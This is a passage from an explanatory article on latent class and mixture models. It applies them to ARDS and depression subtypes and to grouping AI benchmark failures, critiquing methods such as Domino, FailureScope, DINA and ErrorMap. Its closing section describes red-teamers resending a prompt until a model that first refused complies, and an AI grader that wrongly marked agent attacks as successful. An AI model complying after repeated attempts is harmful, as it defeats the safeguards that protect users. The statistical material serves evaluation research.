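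Separate fits to the two trials gave nearly the same two classes. Patients in the smaller class had higher levels of inflammatory proteins, lower blood pressure and more acidic blood. Researchers call the classes "hyperinflammatory" and "hypoinflammatory"; "high-inflammation" and "low-inflammation" are easier to tell apart. Both classes appeared again in FACTT, a trial that compared restricted with generous fluids (Famous, Delucchi and colleagues, 2017, *Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome Subphenotypes Respond Differently to Randomized Fluid Management Strategy*).

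| Trial | Patients | In the high-inflammation class | Deaths within 90 days, low-inflammation | Deaths within 90 days, high-inflammation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMA | 473 | 33% | 23% | 44% |
| ALVEOLI | 549 | 26% | 19% | 51% |
| FACTT | 1,000 | 27% | 22% | 45% |

Choosing two classes took some judgement. In all three trials, a standard score for comparing models kept improving up to five classes. The researchers stopped at two because a significance test showed no clear gain from a third, which in ALVEOLI would have had only four members.

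Studies using other data have found different groups. *Clinical Phenotyping in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* describes a study of proteins in lung fluid that also found a more inflamed and a less inflamed class, but these didn't match the classes from blood, and their death rates of 28% and 13% were not significantly different. *Identification of three classes of acute respiratory distress syndrome* reports three classes from a latent class analysis, and *Advances in acute respiratory distress syndrome* describes a cluster analysis of 3,875 patients that also found three groups. The two original classes recur when researchers take similar measurements from blood, but that doesn't show that ARDS has exactly two subtypes. An October 2026 review, *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes*, still calls the two-class scheme the most reproducible.

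### Whether the classes respond differently to treatment

A subtype is most useful to a doctor if it changes the choice of treatment. Researchers can test for this by reanalyzing randomized trials and comparing the treatments within each class. Because the trials assign treatment at random, the comparison is fair as long as the classes are defined by measurements taken before assignment. *ARDS Subphenotypes* collects the results of such reanalyses.

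| Trial and treatment | Deaths within 90 days, low-inflammation | Deaths within 90 days, high-inflammation |
|---|---|---|
| ALVEOLI, higher air pressure between breaths | 24% | 42% |
| ALVEOLI, lower air pressure between breaths | 16% | 51% |
| FACTT, restricted fluids | 18% | 50% |
| FACTT, generous fluids | 26% | 40% |

In both trials, the treatment with fewer deaths in one class had more deaths in the other. Neither trial found a difference in deaths overall, because the opposite effects largely cancelled out. The evidence that the classes responded differently is stronger for fluids (p = 0.0039) than for air pressure (p = 0.049).

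Famous and colleagues swapped the results for the two fluid treatments in their original report, and the table gives the corrected figures. They had predicted that generous fluids would harm the high-inflammation class, whose blood vessels showed signs of damage that could let fluid leak into tissue. The original figures supported that prediction, but the corrected ones contradict it, so the biological explanation no longer fits. The evidence that the classes respond differently is unchanged.

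The error also misled later researchers. *Longitudinal phenotypes in patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome*, a 2022 reanalysis of FACTT, divided patients into three classes and found that patients in the class most like the high-inflammation one did better with generous fluids. The researchers described this as inconsistent with the earlier study, but it agrees with the corrected figures. Both analyses used the same trial, so the agreement is not an independent replication.

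A 2024 reanalysis, *Identifying novel clinical phenotypes of acute respiratory distress syndrome*, is harder to interpret because it grouped FACTT patients by their daily fluid balance, which the treatment itself altered. Only 13% of patients on restricted fluids fell into the class with more deaths, compared with 35% of those on generous fluids. Within each class, a smaller share of patients died on generous fluids than on restricted fluids (17.0% vs. 18.2% in one class, 47.9% vs. 69.8% in the other). But across both classes, a larger share died on generous fluids (27.7% vs. 24.7%). Patients who accumulated fluid even on the restricted treatment were probably sicker to begin with, so comparing the treatments within the class with more deaths is unfair.

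The statin trials also gave mixed results. Statins lower cholesterol and may reduce inflammation. In the HARP-2 trial, simvastatin improved 28-day survival in the high-inflammation class (p = 0.008) but made no difference in the other. In SAILS, which tested a different statin, rosuvastatin, neither class benefited. The two drugs may have different effects, or the simvastatin result may have been due to chance.

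### Classifying patients at the bedside

All of these comparisons used data from finished trials. A trial that chooses treatment by class has to classify each patient quickly, and the original latent class models can't easily do that because they require each measurement relative to a whole population's average. Famous and colleagues therefore derived a formula that uses two blood proteins and bicarbonate, a measure of blood acidity. Across the three trials, it gave a randomly chosen high-inflammation patient a higher score than a randomly chosen low-inflammation patient 91% to 95% of the time. They tested the formula against the latent class assignments, so its accuracy measures how well it reproduces the classes, not whether the classes are real.

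*Bedside identification of subphenotypes in acute respiratory failure (PHIND)* (Reddy, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar formula in intensive care units in the UK and Ireland. A machine measured the two proteins in about an hour. Of the 490 patients classified, 18% were in the high-inflammation class. Within 60 days, 51% of that class had died, compared with 28% of the low-inflammation class. After adjusting for age, sex, blood oxygen and a general score of illness severity, the odds of death were still 2.3 times as high in the high-inflammation class.

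Reddy and colleagues had expected 25% of patients to be in the high-inflammation class. They suggest that some patients enrolled after their inflammation had fallen. They put a patient in this class if the formula gave a probability of at least 0.5, a threshold they call arbitrary. A previously proposed threshold of 0.274 would probably have put more patients in the class. They think that membership is more likely to be a continuum than a division into two types.

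The PANTHER trial, which began recruiting in November 2025, tests treatments by class. Doctors determine each patient's class and then randomly assign simvastatin, the anti-inflammatory drug baricitinib or usual care, according to ISRCTN's *Precision medicine Adaptive Network platform Trial in Hypoxaemic acutE respiratory failuRe*. This design can show directly whether a drug works in one class and not the other. The Australian part will include up to 200 patients from 14 intensive care units, according to Monash University's *clinical trial to test treatments for acute respiratory distress syndrome awarded $2.3m*.

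UCSF's *Precision Medicine Adaptive Network Platform Trial in Hypoxemic Acute Respiratory Failure* describes an American trial with the same design, which is expected to enroll 300 patients and will measure the proteins with a device called ELLA. When Reddy and colleagues compared devices, ELLA identified fewer high-inflammation patients than the standard laboratory method did. Unless its formula allows for this, the trial may put some high-inflammation patients in the wrong class.

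### Depression subtypes that did not reproduce

Two people diagnosed with depression can have very different symptoms, so researchers have also looked for subtypes of it. *Data-driven subtypes of major depressive disorder* (van Loo, de Jonge and colleagues, 2012) reviewed ten latent class analyses, which found from two to five classes. The classes mainly separated milder from more severe depression, and 62 of the 71 significant differences in individual symptoms between classes fitted that pattern. No particular combination of symptoms consistently emerged as a type.

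A 2020 review, *Reviewing the genetics of heterogeneity in depression*, reached a similar conclusion and added that the results depend on which questionnaire researchers use. Classes that differ only in severity suggest a continuum, which a latent class model can represent only by dividing it into discrete levels.

The 2020 review also warns about studying only people who already have the diagnosis, because the symptoms that define the classes also determined who entered the study. The same problem can arise with AI evaluations. Suppose two unrelated checks each fail on 10% of prompts, and a tester keeps only the prompts that fail at least one. Each check fails on 53% of the remaining prompts. If the checks were still unrelated among these prompts, both would fail on about 28% of them, but both fail on only 5%. A latent class model could account for this shortfall with two spurious types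 of prompt, one for each check. The tester can avoid this by including the prompts that passed both checks.

Data-driven subtypes have not replaced the official ones in depression research. *Physical, Cognitive, Social, and Functional Health Correlates of Major Depressive Disorder Subtypes*, a 2025 review, included twelve studies that used subtypes from the standard diagnostic manual and four that used data-driven ones.

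### What made a class credible to clinicians

The ARDS classes gained support partly because they reappeared when researchers fitted separate models to different trials. This is a harder test than applying one fitted model to new patients, since a two-class model will sort any new patients into two groups. *Latent Class Analysis-Derived Subphenotypes are Generalizable to Observational Cohorts* (Sinha, Delucchi and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to patients outside trials. However, Calfee was an author of this study, the three trial analyses and the bedside study, so replications by unconnected teams would add stronger support. The equivalent test for a failure group is to collect new prompts and fit a new latent class model to the results.

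The classes also had different death rates, although the researchers had not used deaths to form them. This is only modest evidence for the classes, because dividing patients by almost any measure of severity would produce such a difference. A difference in response to treatment is more informative. In FACTT, class predicted which fluid treatment worked better, whereas a general severity score did not (p = 0.25 or higher). An AI tester could likewise use results left out when forming the groups to check whether a fix, such as a new system prompt, helps one group of prompts but not another.

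A short rule let other hospitals classify their own ARDS patients and test the claim. Depression research has no agreed set of data-driven classes for such a rule to identify. A rule for AI prompts would be most useful if it used features visible before the system answers, so that developers could route risky requests elsewhere. Its cut-off and measurements also need to be public, because in ARDS both affected how many patients were classified as high-inflammation.

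## Finding failure groups in benchmark results

To group failures in benchmark results, you have to decide what makes two failures alike. Their inputs may be similar, the same models may fail on both inputs, or both inputs may require the same skill that the models lack. Each definition leads to a different method, and not all of these methods are mixture models.

### Grouping by inputs: Domino

Some programs that detect collapsed lungs on X-rays learned to rely on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. They often missed collapsed lungs in untreated patients without a drain. X-ray collections may not record whether a drain is visible, so a tester can't always calculate the error rate for that group directly.

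*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a mixture model to search for such groups among the errors of image classifiers. For each image, the model uses the true label, the classifier's prediction and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar images get similar lists. For everyday photographs, the embeddings come from CLIP, a network trained on images paired with captions.

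Domino's model assumes that each image belongs to one of $K$ components. Within a component, the embedding $z$ follows a normal distribution, the label $y$ and the prediction $\hat y$ each follow a categorical distribution, and all three are independent. Because the embedding is continuous, this is a mixture model but not a latent class model. The expectation-maximisation algorithm finds the values that maximise

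$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,N(z_i\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k)\,P(y_i\mid k)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid k)^{\gamma}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of component $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the mean and spread of its embeddings.

The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much errors affect the grouping. Without it, a single label and a single prediction would have little effect, because an embedding can have 128 numbers even after compression. Eyuboglu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10. At that setting, a prediction that is twice as probable in one component as in another favours the first component by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, instead of 2. Raising $\gamma$ gives groups with more errors, but their images look less alike. The exponent also means that the formula is no longer a true likelihood, so the membership values overstate how certain the grouping is.

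The algorithm needs initial group memberships. When these came from k-means clusters of the embeddings, the resulting groups mixed errors with correct predictions. Eyuboglu and colleagues instead started each group with images that had the same combination of label and prediction, such as false positives.

They fitted 25 components and ranked them by the total difference between the predicted and true shares of each class. If 10% of the images in a component show birds but the classifier predicts birds in 80%, the score is |0.8 − 0.1| + |0.2 − 0.9| = 1.4, out of a possible 2. But a component made up half of false positives and half of false negatives scores zero, although every prediction in it is wrong. The starting memberships and the high $\gamma$ make such mixtures less likely.

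To test the method on failure groups whose members they already knew, the researchers created 1,235 test cases by altering training data and then training a classifier on the result. They made a subclass rare, gave a subclass wrong labels, or made the label correlate with something irrelevant, as when most photographs of birds also show sky. They kept a case only if the classifier's accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the planted group.

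Domino found the planted group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The measure was fairly lenient. It was the share of planted-group images among the top ten in whichever reported group matched best, so a method could score perfectly after finding ten images out of a thousand. But a trained classifier may also have real weaknesses that nobody planted, and finding those did not raise Domino's score.

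When the label correlated with something irrelevant in everyday photographs, the much simpler method of sorting images by true label and prediction, without an embedding, beat the mixture model. This makes sense because a classifier that mistakes sky for birds will have false positives that mostly show sky. The mixture model was far better at finding rare or mislabelled subclasses. For these, an average of 64% of its top ten images belonged to the planted group, about twice the figure for the next-best method.

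The results also depended on the embedding. On everyday photographs, replacing CLIP's embeddings with the classifier's own internal activations lowered the average by nearly 15 percentage points. Grouping by inputs can find a shared weakness only if the embedding places the affected inputs close together.

### Whether people can tell what a group means

A group of images is not much use until someone can say what the images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could do this correctly. They trained a model to detect objects in photographs and chose five kinds of object, including trains, giraffes and broccoli. For each object, they took four groups from Domino, four from PlaneSpot, and four random sets of errors as a baseline. PlaneSpot is a different method from Domino, but it also clusters embeddings taking the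 model's errors into account.

Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 of these 60 groups, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they looked at the top 20 images, wrote a description of where the model did badly, and marked the images that matched the description. Three students described each group, for a total of 180 descriptions.

The researchers then checked each description by looking for up to 40 images that matched it, whether or not the model had failed on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general. They found fewer than 15 matching images for 44 descriptions, so the comparison of correctness covers the other 136.

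| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups both had significantly more matching images than the random errors did, but only Domino's had a significantly higher share of correct descriptions. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study used 15 participants and one detection model. Groups that looked coherent were no more likely to lead to correct descriptions. Among the descriptions for the two methods that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all their descriptions.

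Johnson and colleagues think the cause is that these methods select for errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of all trains and 30% of trains in snow. Out of 1,000 photographs of trains in snow, it fails on about 300, and an algorithm can easily fill a group with 20 of those failures. Every image in the group shows snow, yet snow makes no difference to the error rate. The group can't show this because it leaves out the roughly 700 snowy photographs on which the model succeeded.

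The students also disagreed with one another. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, and for 30% each student gave a different one. Everyone saw broccoli on pizza in one group, but in many others most of the images had several features in common. A tester who finds a group of failing prompts can run the researchers' check by writing new prompts that fit the group's description and measuring how often the system fails on them.

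### Grouping by outcomes: FailureScope

The same models may fail on tasks that look nothing alike. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups benchmark tasks mainly by which models pass and fail them. Each task is a unit, and the results of 18 models on it are the indicators. Saban started with 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions, and kept the 1,253 that at least one of four recent models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) had failed.

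The method has four main steps:

1. Write each task's results as a list of 18 numbers, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Fill each empty cell with that model's average.
2. Scale this list and an embedding of the task's text to the same length, then join them with a weight of 0.9 on the results and 0.1 on the text.
3. Compress the combined list to 30 numbers with UMAP, a program that tries to keep near neighbours near one another.
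4. Find the groups with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for regions where points are dense and leaves isolated points out.

HDBSCAN sets the number of groups from the density of the points and a minimum group size. Unlike a mixture model, it doesn't estimate the probability of each outcome in each group. Saban reports 25 groups, with 3% of tasks left out. About 87% of the groups contain tasks from at least two benchmarks, an overlap that a tester would miss by looking at one benchmark at a time. GPT-5.4 then read five typical members of each group and gave the group a name.

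One group consists of word problems about people's ages. GPT-5.4 passed all of them, while Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023, failed all of them. But for many other groups, the outcomes give little information. All four recent models failed 836 of the 1,253 tasks, and 809 of those came from two benchmarks, MMLU and the programming test MBPP.

These failures are more likely to come from a fault in how the test software posed or marked the questions than from a real gap in knowledge. All four models failed the same 356 of the 500 MMLU questions, so none of them can have scored above 29%, when guessing among four options would give 25%. On ARC-Challenge, another multiple-choice test, at least one of the four failed only 8% of questions. In a group of tasks about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% and Llama-3 70B, a much older model, failed 7%. Selecting tasks that recent models fail exaggerates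 that gap, but it can't explain the near-chance MMLU scores. The results for Llama and 11 other models came from an archived public leaderboard, which did its own marking.

### How much the filled-in results matter

Saban also had to fill in 55.2% of the outcomes in the table because the leaderboard models were missing results. The six models he ran himself had results on every benchmark, so the 12 leaderboard models must have had real results for only about 17% of the hard tasks on average.

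Filling in averages makes tasks look alike for a reason that has nothing to do with how models fail. The leaderboard had no results for MBPP, so every MBPP task received the same 12 filled-in numbers. If the six remaining models all fail two such tasks, the two lists are identical. Only the text can then separate them, and a weight of 0.1 is enough when nothing else differs. The reported failure rates fit this explanation:

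| Group | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-nano | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Four leaderboard models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 96% | 95% | 95% | 94% | no results |
| Astronomy | 94% | 96% | 91% | 93% | no results |
| Business ethics | 97% | 96% | 93% | 93% | no results |

These three response profiles are almost the same, so a latent class model fitted to the outcomes alone would be unlikely to separate them. They are probably groups of topics more than groups of failures.

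The number of groups also changes greatly with the analyst's choices. The table includes the silhouette, a common measure of how tight and well separated clusters are. A task's silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the other tasks in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the tasks in the nearest other group. The average over tasks ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values are better.

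| Version of the analysis | Groups | Tasks left out | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported version | 25 | 3.0% | 0.12 |
| Rerun of the reported version | 23 | 2.4% | 0.14 |
| No text | 16 | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| Text weight of 0.3 | 14 | 23.7% | 0.28 |
| Empty cells filled with 0.5 | 14 | 1.0% | 0.68 |
| Empty cells filled with 0 | 10 | 0.9% | 0.77 |
| No filling-in | 13 | 1.0% | 0.56 |

Saban writes that he chose the text weight by silhouette and that filling in the averages improved the clustering, but the reported version has the worst silhouette of the seven. It leaves out fewer tasks than the versions that change the text weight, and its finer groups may be more useful to a developer. Filling empty cells with 0 could also raise the silhouette artificially, by making tasks with the same gaps look nearly identical. The figures don't establish which number of groups is right. A further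 analysis that varied the minimum group size produced only 7 to 10 groups before any large ones were subdivided, although the main account describes splitting just one group in two to reach 25.

Saban attributes the change from 25 groups to 23 to random variation in the clustering. Finding out how many tasks changed groups would require comparing the memberships directly. He also tested stability by drawing 50 random samples of the tasks and clustering each one. The groupings agreed almost perfectly, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.99, where 1 means two groupings are identical and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. But each task kept the same embedding in all 50 samples, so this check didn't vary the set of models, the filled-in values or the text weight, which are the choices that matter most according to the table above.

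### A permutation test that favours the reported groups

A silhouette of 0.12 is low, so Saban tested whether it could have arisen by chance. He shuffled each model's results among the tasks, which kept every model's pass rate but broke any link between the failures of different models. He did this 1,000 times, recalculating the silhouette each time. The shuffled tables averaged −0.085, and none reached the real table's 0.14.

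The comparison is unfair because each task kept its original group label. Those labels came from running HDBSCAN on the real table, and it was not rerun to find new groups in the shuffled ones. Even data with no groups can pass such a test. For example, if an analyst splits 1,000 numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1 into a lower half and an upper half, the silhouette is about 0.63. Shuffling the numbers while keeping the labels in place lowers it to about 0, so the result would be overwhelmingly significant.

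Shuffling also scatters the filled-in cells. In the real table they occur in blocks, because the same 12 models lack the same benchmarks, and those blocks create similarities between tasks. The test can't separate these similarities from those caused by models failing together. It does show that at least some of the 18 columns are related, but a smooth range from easy to hard tasks would be enough to produce that result. A proper test would repeat the whole clustering on each simulated table. Saban writes that doing so 1,000 times would have used most of his computing budget.

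Keeping only tasks that at least one recent model failed can also create spurious groups, such as a group of tasks that only one model fails. Studying only diagnosed patients can create spurious groups in depression research in the same way.

### Tests on models left out of the grouping

The strongest evidence for FailureScope comes from a test that left out one model at a time. Saban rebuilt the groups from the other 17 models and checked whether they helped describe the one left out.

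One test measured how well the groups could be ranked from the model's weakest to its strongest after running the model on only a few tasks. Kendall's tau compares the estimated ranking with the true one. It is 1 if the orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| How the tasks were chosen | 10 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By failure group | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
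| Spread over the benchmarks | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| By uncertainty of the outcome | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| At random | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

Sampling by group was clearly better with 50 tasks, but with 100 it was no better than spreading the tasks over the benchmarks. Its score fell between 50 and 100 tasks, which more data shouldn't cause, but the margins of error are wide enough that the drop could be due to chance. The test also favors sampling by group, because the goal is to rank the groups and only this method uses them to choose tasks. The groups are therefore a convenient way to plan a small evaluation if the tester already cares about them.

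The other test was to predict which groups the left-out model would mostly fail, without running it at all. The measure, AUC, is the chance that a group the model mostly fails gets a higher predicted failure rate than a group it mostly passes, so random guessing gives 0.5. The headline result of 0.88 came from a simple baseline that copies the results of the most similar model. Averaging over the five most similar models gave 0.84, and taking the majority result across all the training models gave 0.74.

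These figures show that similar models have similar weaknesses, which is useful to know before testing a new one. They are weaker evidence that the 25 groups are the right ones. Several of the 18 models are closely related, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and copying results from a related model could work just as well for tasks grouped by benchmark or topic. With the five-model method, predictions scored 0.95 or higher for all six models that Saban ran himself, but 0.51 for Yi-34B, whose results came from the leaderboard.

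To check the names, GPT-5.4-nano read ten tasks from each group in an earlier version with 15 groups, and judged that only 55% matched their group's name. The share was 93% for arithmetic groups and 30% for the parts of the largest group.

Saban also applied the method to 363 conversations with five models, this time without text, and found six groups with a silhouette of 0.92. The silhouette is high partly because many rows are identical. All five models failed the 162 conversations in the largest group, most of which were long. In another group of 21 conversations, GPT-5.4 failed nearly every time and the other four models always passed, which Saban thinks was a fault in the test software. In a third dataset, which covered attacks on AI agents, one of three groups consisted of attacks that an AI grader often marked as successful even though the agents had run no network commands. Exposing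 a broken test, as the empty Pythia answers did, can be the most useful thing a group does.

### An explicit latent class model of skills

A latent class model makes its assumptions about failures explicit. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) fits one called DINA to results on difficult mathematics problems. DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate", comes from educational testing, where it helps teachers identify which skills a student lacks. Here the units are language models and the indicators are their answers, so the method sorts the language models into classes while also learning which problems need the same skills.

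DINA assumes that a language model either has or lacks each of $K$ skills. A class is one combination of skills, so there are $2^K$ classes. A table called the Q-matrix records which skills each problem requires. Let $\alpha_{ik}$ be 1 if model $i$ has skill $k$, and let $q_{jk}$ be 1 if problem $j$ requires it. Then

$$\eta_{ij}=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{ik}^{\,q_{jk}},\qquad P(\text{model } i \text{ solves problem } j)=c_j^{\,\eta_{ij}}\,g_j^{\,1-\eta_{ij}}$$

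The value $\eta_{ij}$ is 1 if the model has every skill the problem requires, and 0 otherwise. A model with all the required skills solves the problem with probability $c_j$, so it slips with probability $1-c_j$. Any other model solves it with probability $g_j$, the chance of a lucky guess.

Suppose a problem requires solving equations and finding the range of a function, with $c=0.5$ and $g=0.15$. The two skills divide models into four classes, but DINA uses only two probabilities. Models with both skills solve the problem half the time, and models with one or neither solve it 15% of the time. This strict rule keeps DINA manageable. With 28 skills there are 268 million classes, and an ordinary latent class model would need a separate probability for each problem in each class, or 242 billion for 903 problems. DINA needs two per problem, or 1,806, plus the Q-matrix.

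In education, experts usually fill in the Q-matrix by hand. Liu and colleagues made a first draft from the text of the problems and their solutions. They calculated an embedding for each, compressed the embeddings with UMAP and grouped them with hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest clusters and is not a mixture model. They discouraged merges across the benchmark's seven official subject areas and obtained 28 clusters with at least ten problems each. They used Gemini 3 Pro to propose a skill name for each cluster, then checked the name against the cluster's most distinctive words.

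The draft assigns each problem exactly one skill, but it serves only as a prior. Each entry in the final Q-matrix has a 90% prior probability of matching the draft. For each problem, 27 of the 28 draft entries are 0, and each of these has a 10% prior probability of being 1 in the final matrix, so the prior mean is 3.6 skills per problem.

### Estimating the skills

Summing over 268 million classes for every language model would take too long. Liu and colleagues instead treat each model's skills as unknowns to estimate directly, with an algorithm that repeats four steps:

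1. For each model and skill, compare how well the model's answers fit if it has the skill and if it lacks it. Draw "has" or "lacks" at random with the resulting probabilities.
2. For each problem and skill, do the same for the entry in the Q-matrix, and include the prior from the text.
3. For each problem, count the correct answers from models that have all the required skills and from models that don't. Blend these counts with those from earlier rounds, giving each new round less weight than the last.
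4. Divide the counts to get new values of $c_j$ and $g_j$.

The second step shows how much the text matters. Suppose the draft doesn't list a particular skill for a problem with $c=0.5$ and $g=0.15$. The only answers that help decide whether to add it are from models that lack this skill but have all the others the problem requires. Each wrong answer from such a model adds log(0.85/0.5) = 0.53 to the log-odds that the problem requires the skill, and each correct answer subtracts log(0.5/0.15) = 1.20. The prior subtracts log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Five wrong answers therefore outweigh the prior, and with thousands of language models the text has little influence on most entries. The text still ties each skill number to a topic, and so gives the skills their names.

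The random draws resemble Gibbs sampling, but the shrinking weights make the algorithm converge to a single estimate, so it doesn't return a full posterior for the Q-matrix. Users have to rerun it from other starting points to check whether a different set of skills fits equally well.

Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated data in which they knew the true skills. With 30 skills, 1,000 problems, 3,000 models and error rates of 30% for both slips and guesses, it got 98% of the individual skills right. It got a model's whole list of skills right only 61% of the time, but this rose to 94% with 2,000 problems. The largest simulation took about seven minutes. The simulated data followed DINA's rules exactly, so the results show only how well the algorithm works when its assumptions are true.

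### What the skills explained

The real data came from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Liu and colleagues removed problems that fewer than 5% of models solved and models that solved fewer than 5% of problems, leaving 2,765 models and 903 problems.

Some of the algorithm's changes to the draft are easy to understand. One problem asks for the shortest distance from the origin to a curve. The draft listed only the range of functions, and the algorithm added solving equations, which the solution requires. Another problem mentions two equations with a common root. The draft assigned it to complex numbers because they appear in the written solution, but the algorithm moved it to solving equations and the range of functions. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate typical changes, so they don't show how often a change makes sense.

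The estimated skills also differ between model families. For DeepSeek models, the estimated probability of having a skill averaged 0.58 for common divisors and multiples but only 0.20 for vector operations, a difference a developer could act on.

Other results raise doubts about the skills. A model that supposedly has every skill a problem requires still fails it about half the time. Liu and colleagues call this failure rate the slip rate and give an average of 0.53. In their formula the same symbol stands for the chance of success, but either reading gives roughly one half. The slip rate was also much higher on problems that few models solved (its correlation with the share of correct answers was −0.88). The skills therefore leave out much of what makes a problem hard, and that difficulty shows up in the slip rate instead.

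Across language models, the average estimated skill had a rank correlation of 0.96 with plain accuracy. Liu and colleagues take this as support for the estimates, and a low correlation would have been worrying. But both measures come from the same answers, and they would also correlate highly if the models differed mainly in general ability. Evidence that 28 separate skills exist would have to show that the differences between skills predict answers the algorithm hadn't seen.

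Liu and colleagues also cite a theorem guaranteeing that the estimates approach the truth as the amount of data grows. One condition is that every combination of skills occurs among the models. With 28 skills, this would take at least 268 million models, so the guarantee doesn't apply to this dataset. The estimates can still be useful, because the algorithm recovered most skills in the simulations, which broke the same condition. However, many of the 2,765 models are variants of the same few base models, so they provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

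### Categories written by language models

Pass/fail results don't show why an answer was wrong. Two models may fail the same problem for different reasons, as when one miscalculates and the other leaves half of the question unanswered. A language model can read the answers and describe what went wrong.

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories. For each wrong answer, a language model received the question, any reference answer and some correct answers from other models. It identified the first major mistake and gave it a short label. It then merged the labels into categories, revised the categories in batches, and assigned each mistake to one category. The method uses no mixture model or clustering algorithm.

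The most common category was faulty logical reasoning, followed by answers that left out something the question required, a problem researchers have studied much less. On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, about 44% of errors had little to do with reasoning and were mostly slips such as miscalculations, miscounts and missing details. A developer who saw only the scores might have tried to improve the model's reasoning when many of its errors had other causes.

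This analysis includes only wrong answers, so the size of a category is not a failure rate. Unit conversion errors may be rare only because few questions involve units. To measure how often a model makes them, a tester would also have to count the questions on which it converted units correctly.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked their 17 categories and found that about 95% of the errors fitted one of them. When a second language model had to choose between an error's assigned category and another picked at random, it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This test is easy, because guessing would give 50% and the random alternative is often plainly wrong. A more demanding comparison used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose creators had sorted GPT-4o's errors by hand. The automatic method produced a similar breakdown. The researchers also rebuilt the categories with different prompts,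 sample sizes and language models, compared the results by eye, and found no large differences. This suggests that the list of categories is fairly stable, but the comparison didn't test whether the same wrong answer would land in the same category each time.

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looks for new failures instead of sorting old ones. A language model writes new questions and uses web searches and code to check the answers. Some questions explore new topics, and others are variations on earlier questions. The method focuses on areas where it finds more failures. GPT-5.2 then describes each error, and HDBSCAN clusters embeddings of each question together with its error description. A language model then writes a description of each cluster.

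That last step partly addresses the problem that the students had with Domino and PlaneSpot. The language model receives typical failures and failures from the edge of the cluster, each paired with the most similar question that the tested system got right. This makes it easier to reject a description that would also cover the successes. A description that is kept is still a hypothesis, and testing it requires new questions.

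Huang and colleagues found 19 clusters of failures for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with four when they clustered its failures on existing benchmarks. The search itself may have caused some of the increase. When the program finds a failure and writes several variations on it, the variations have similar embeddings and can form a cluster even if the weakness is no more important than others. Models with higher error rates also tended to have more clusters (a correlation of 0.86). Huang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that weaker models fail in more ways, but more failures also give HDBSCAN more points to cluster.

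HDBSCAN left between 32% and 51% of the failures unclustered for the five models with reported figures, so the descriptions cover only some of the failures. Huang and colleagues report that the clusters were highly stable when they varied the clustering settings, but those checks start from one collection of failures. To know whether a weakness is real, a tester would need to see whether it also appears in a second search, which would generate different questions.

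## Repeated attempts and fallible graders in red-team results

Most benchmark results record one answer per question. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its failures, often send the same prompt many times, because a system that refuses once may comply on a later try. Each prompt then has a failure count, such as 3 out of 20. An AI grader usually decides which responses are failures, so its mistakes affect the counts.

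### Counting failures over repeated runs

If every run of a prompt has the same independent chance of failing, the failure count follows a binomial distribution. A mixture of binomials allows that chance to differ between classes of prompts. With $N$ runs per prompt, the probability of exactly $y$ failures is

$$P(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\binom{N}{y}\,p_k^{\,y}\,(1-p_k)^{N-y}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of class $k$ and $p_k$ is its failure probability. This is a latent class model whose indicators are the runs. Because the runs are interchangeable, each class has one failure probability instead of a different one for each indicator.

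Suppose 10% of prompts are failure-prone and fail on 64% of runs, while the rest fail on 4%. A prompt that fails once in five runs then has a 3% chance of being failure-prone. The chance is 60% with two failures and 98% with three.

As with the random and fixed systems, a single run can't separate the classes. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that a single run gives each prompt an observed failure rate of either 0 or 1. The run therefore shows only the average attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. In an example from *Strong identifiability and parameter learning in regression with heterogeneous response* (2022) with two equally large classes, raising one class's failure probability and lowering the other's by the same amount leaves the single-run results unchanged.

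### How many runs the classes need

A mixture of $K$ binomials has $2K-1$ parameters: $K$ failure probabilities and $K-1$ free weights. With $N$ runs there are $N+1$ possible counts, so the data supply $N$ free values. The tester therefore needs

$$N\ge 2K-1$$

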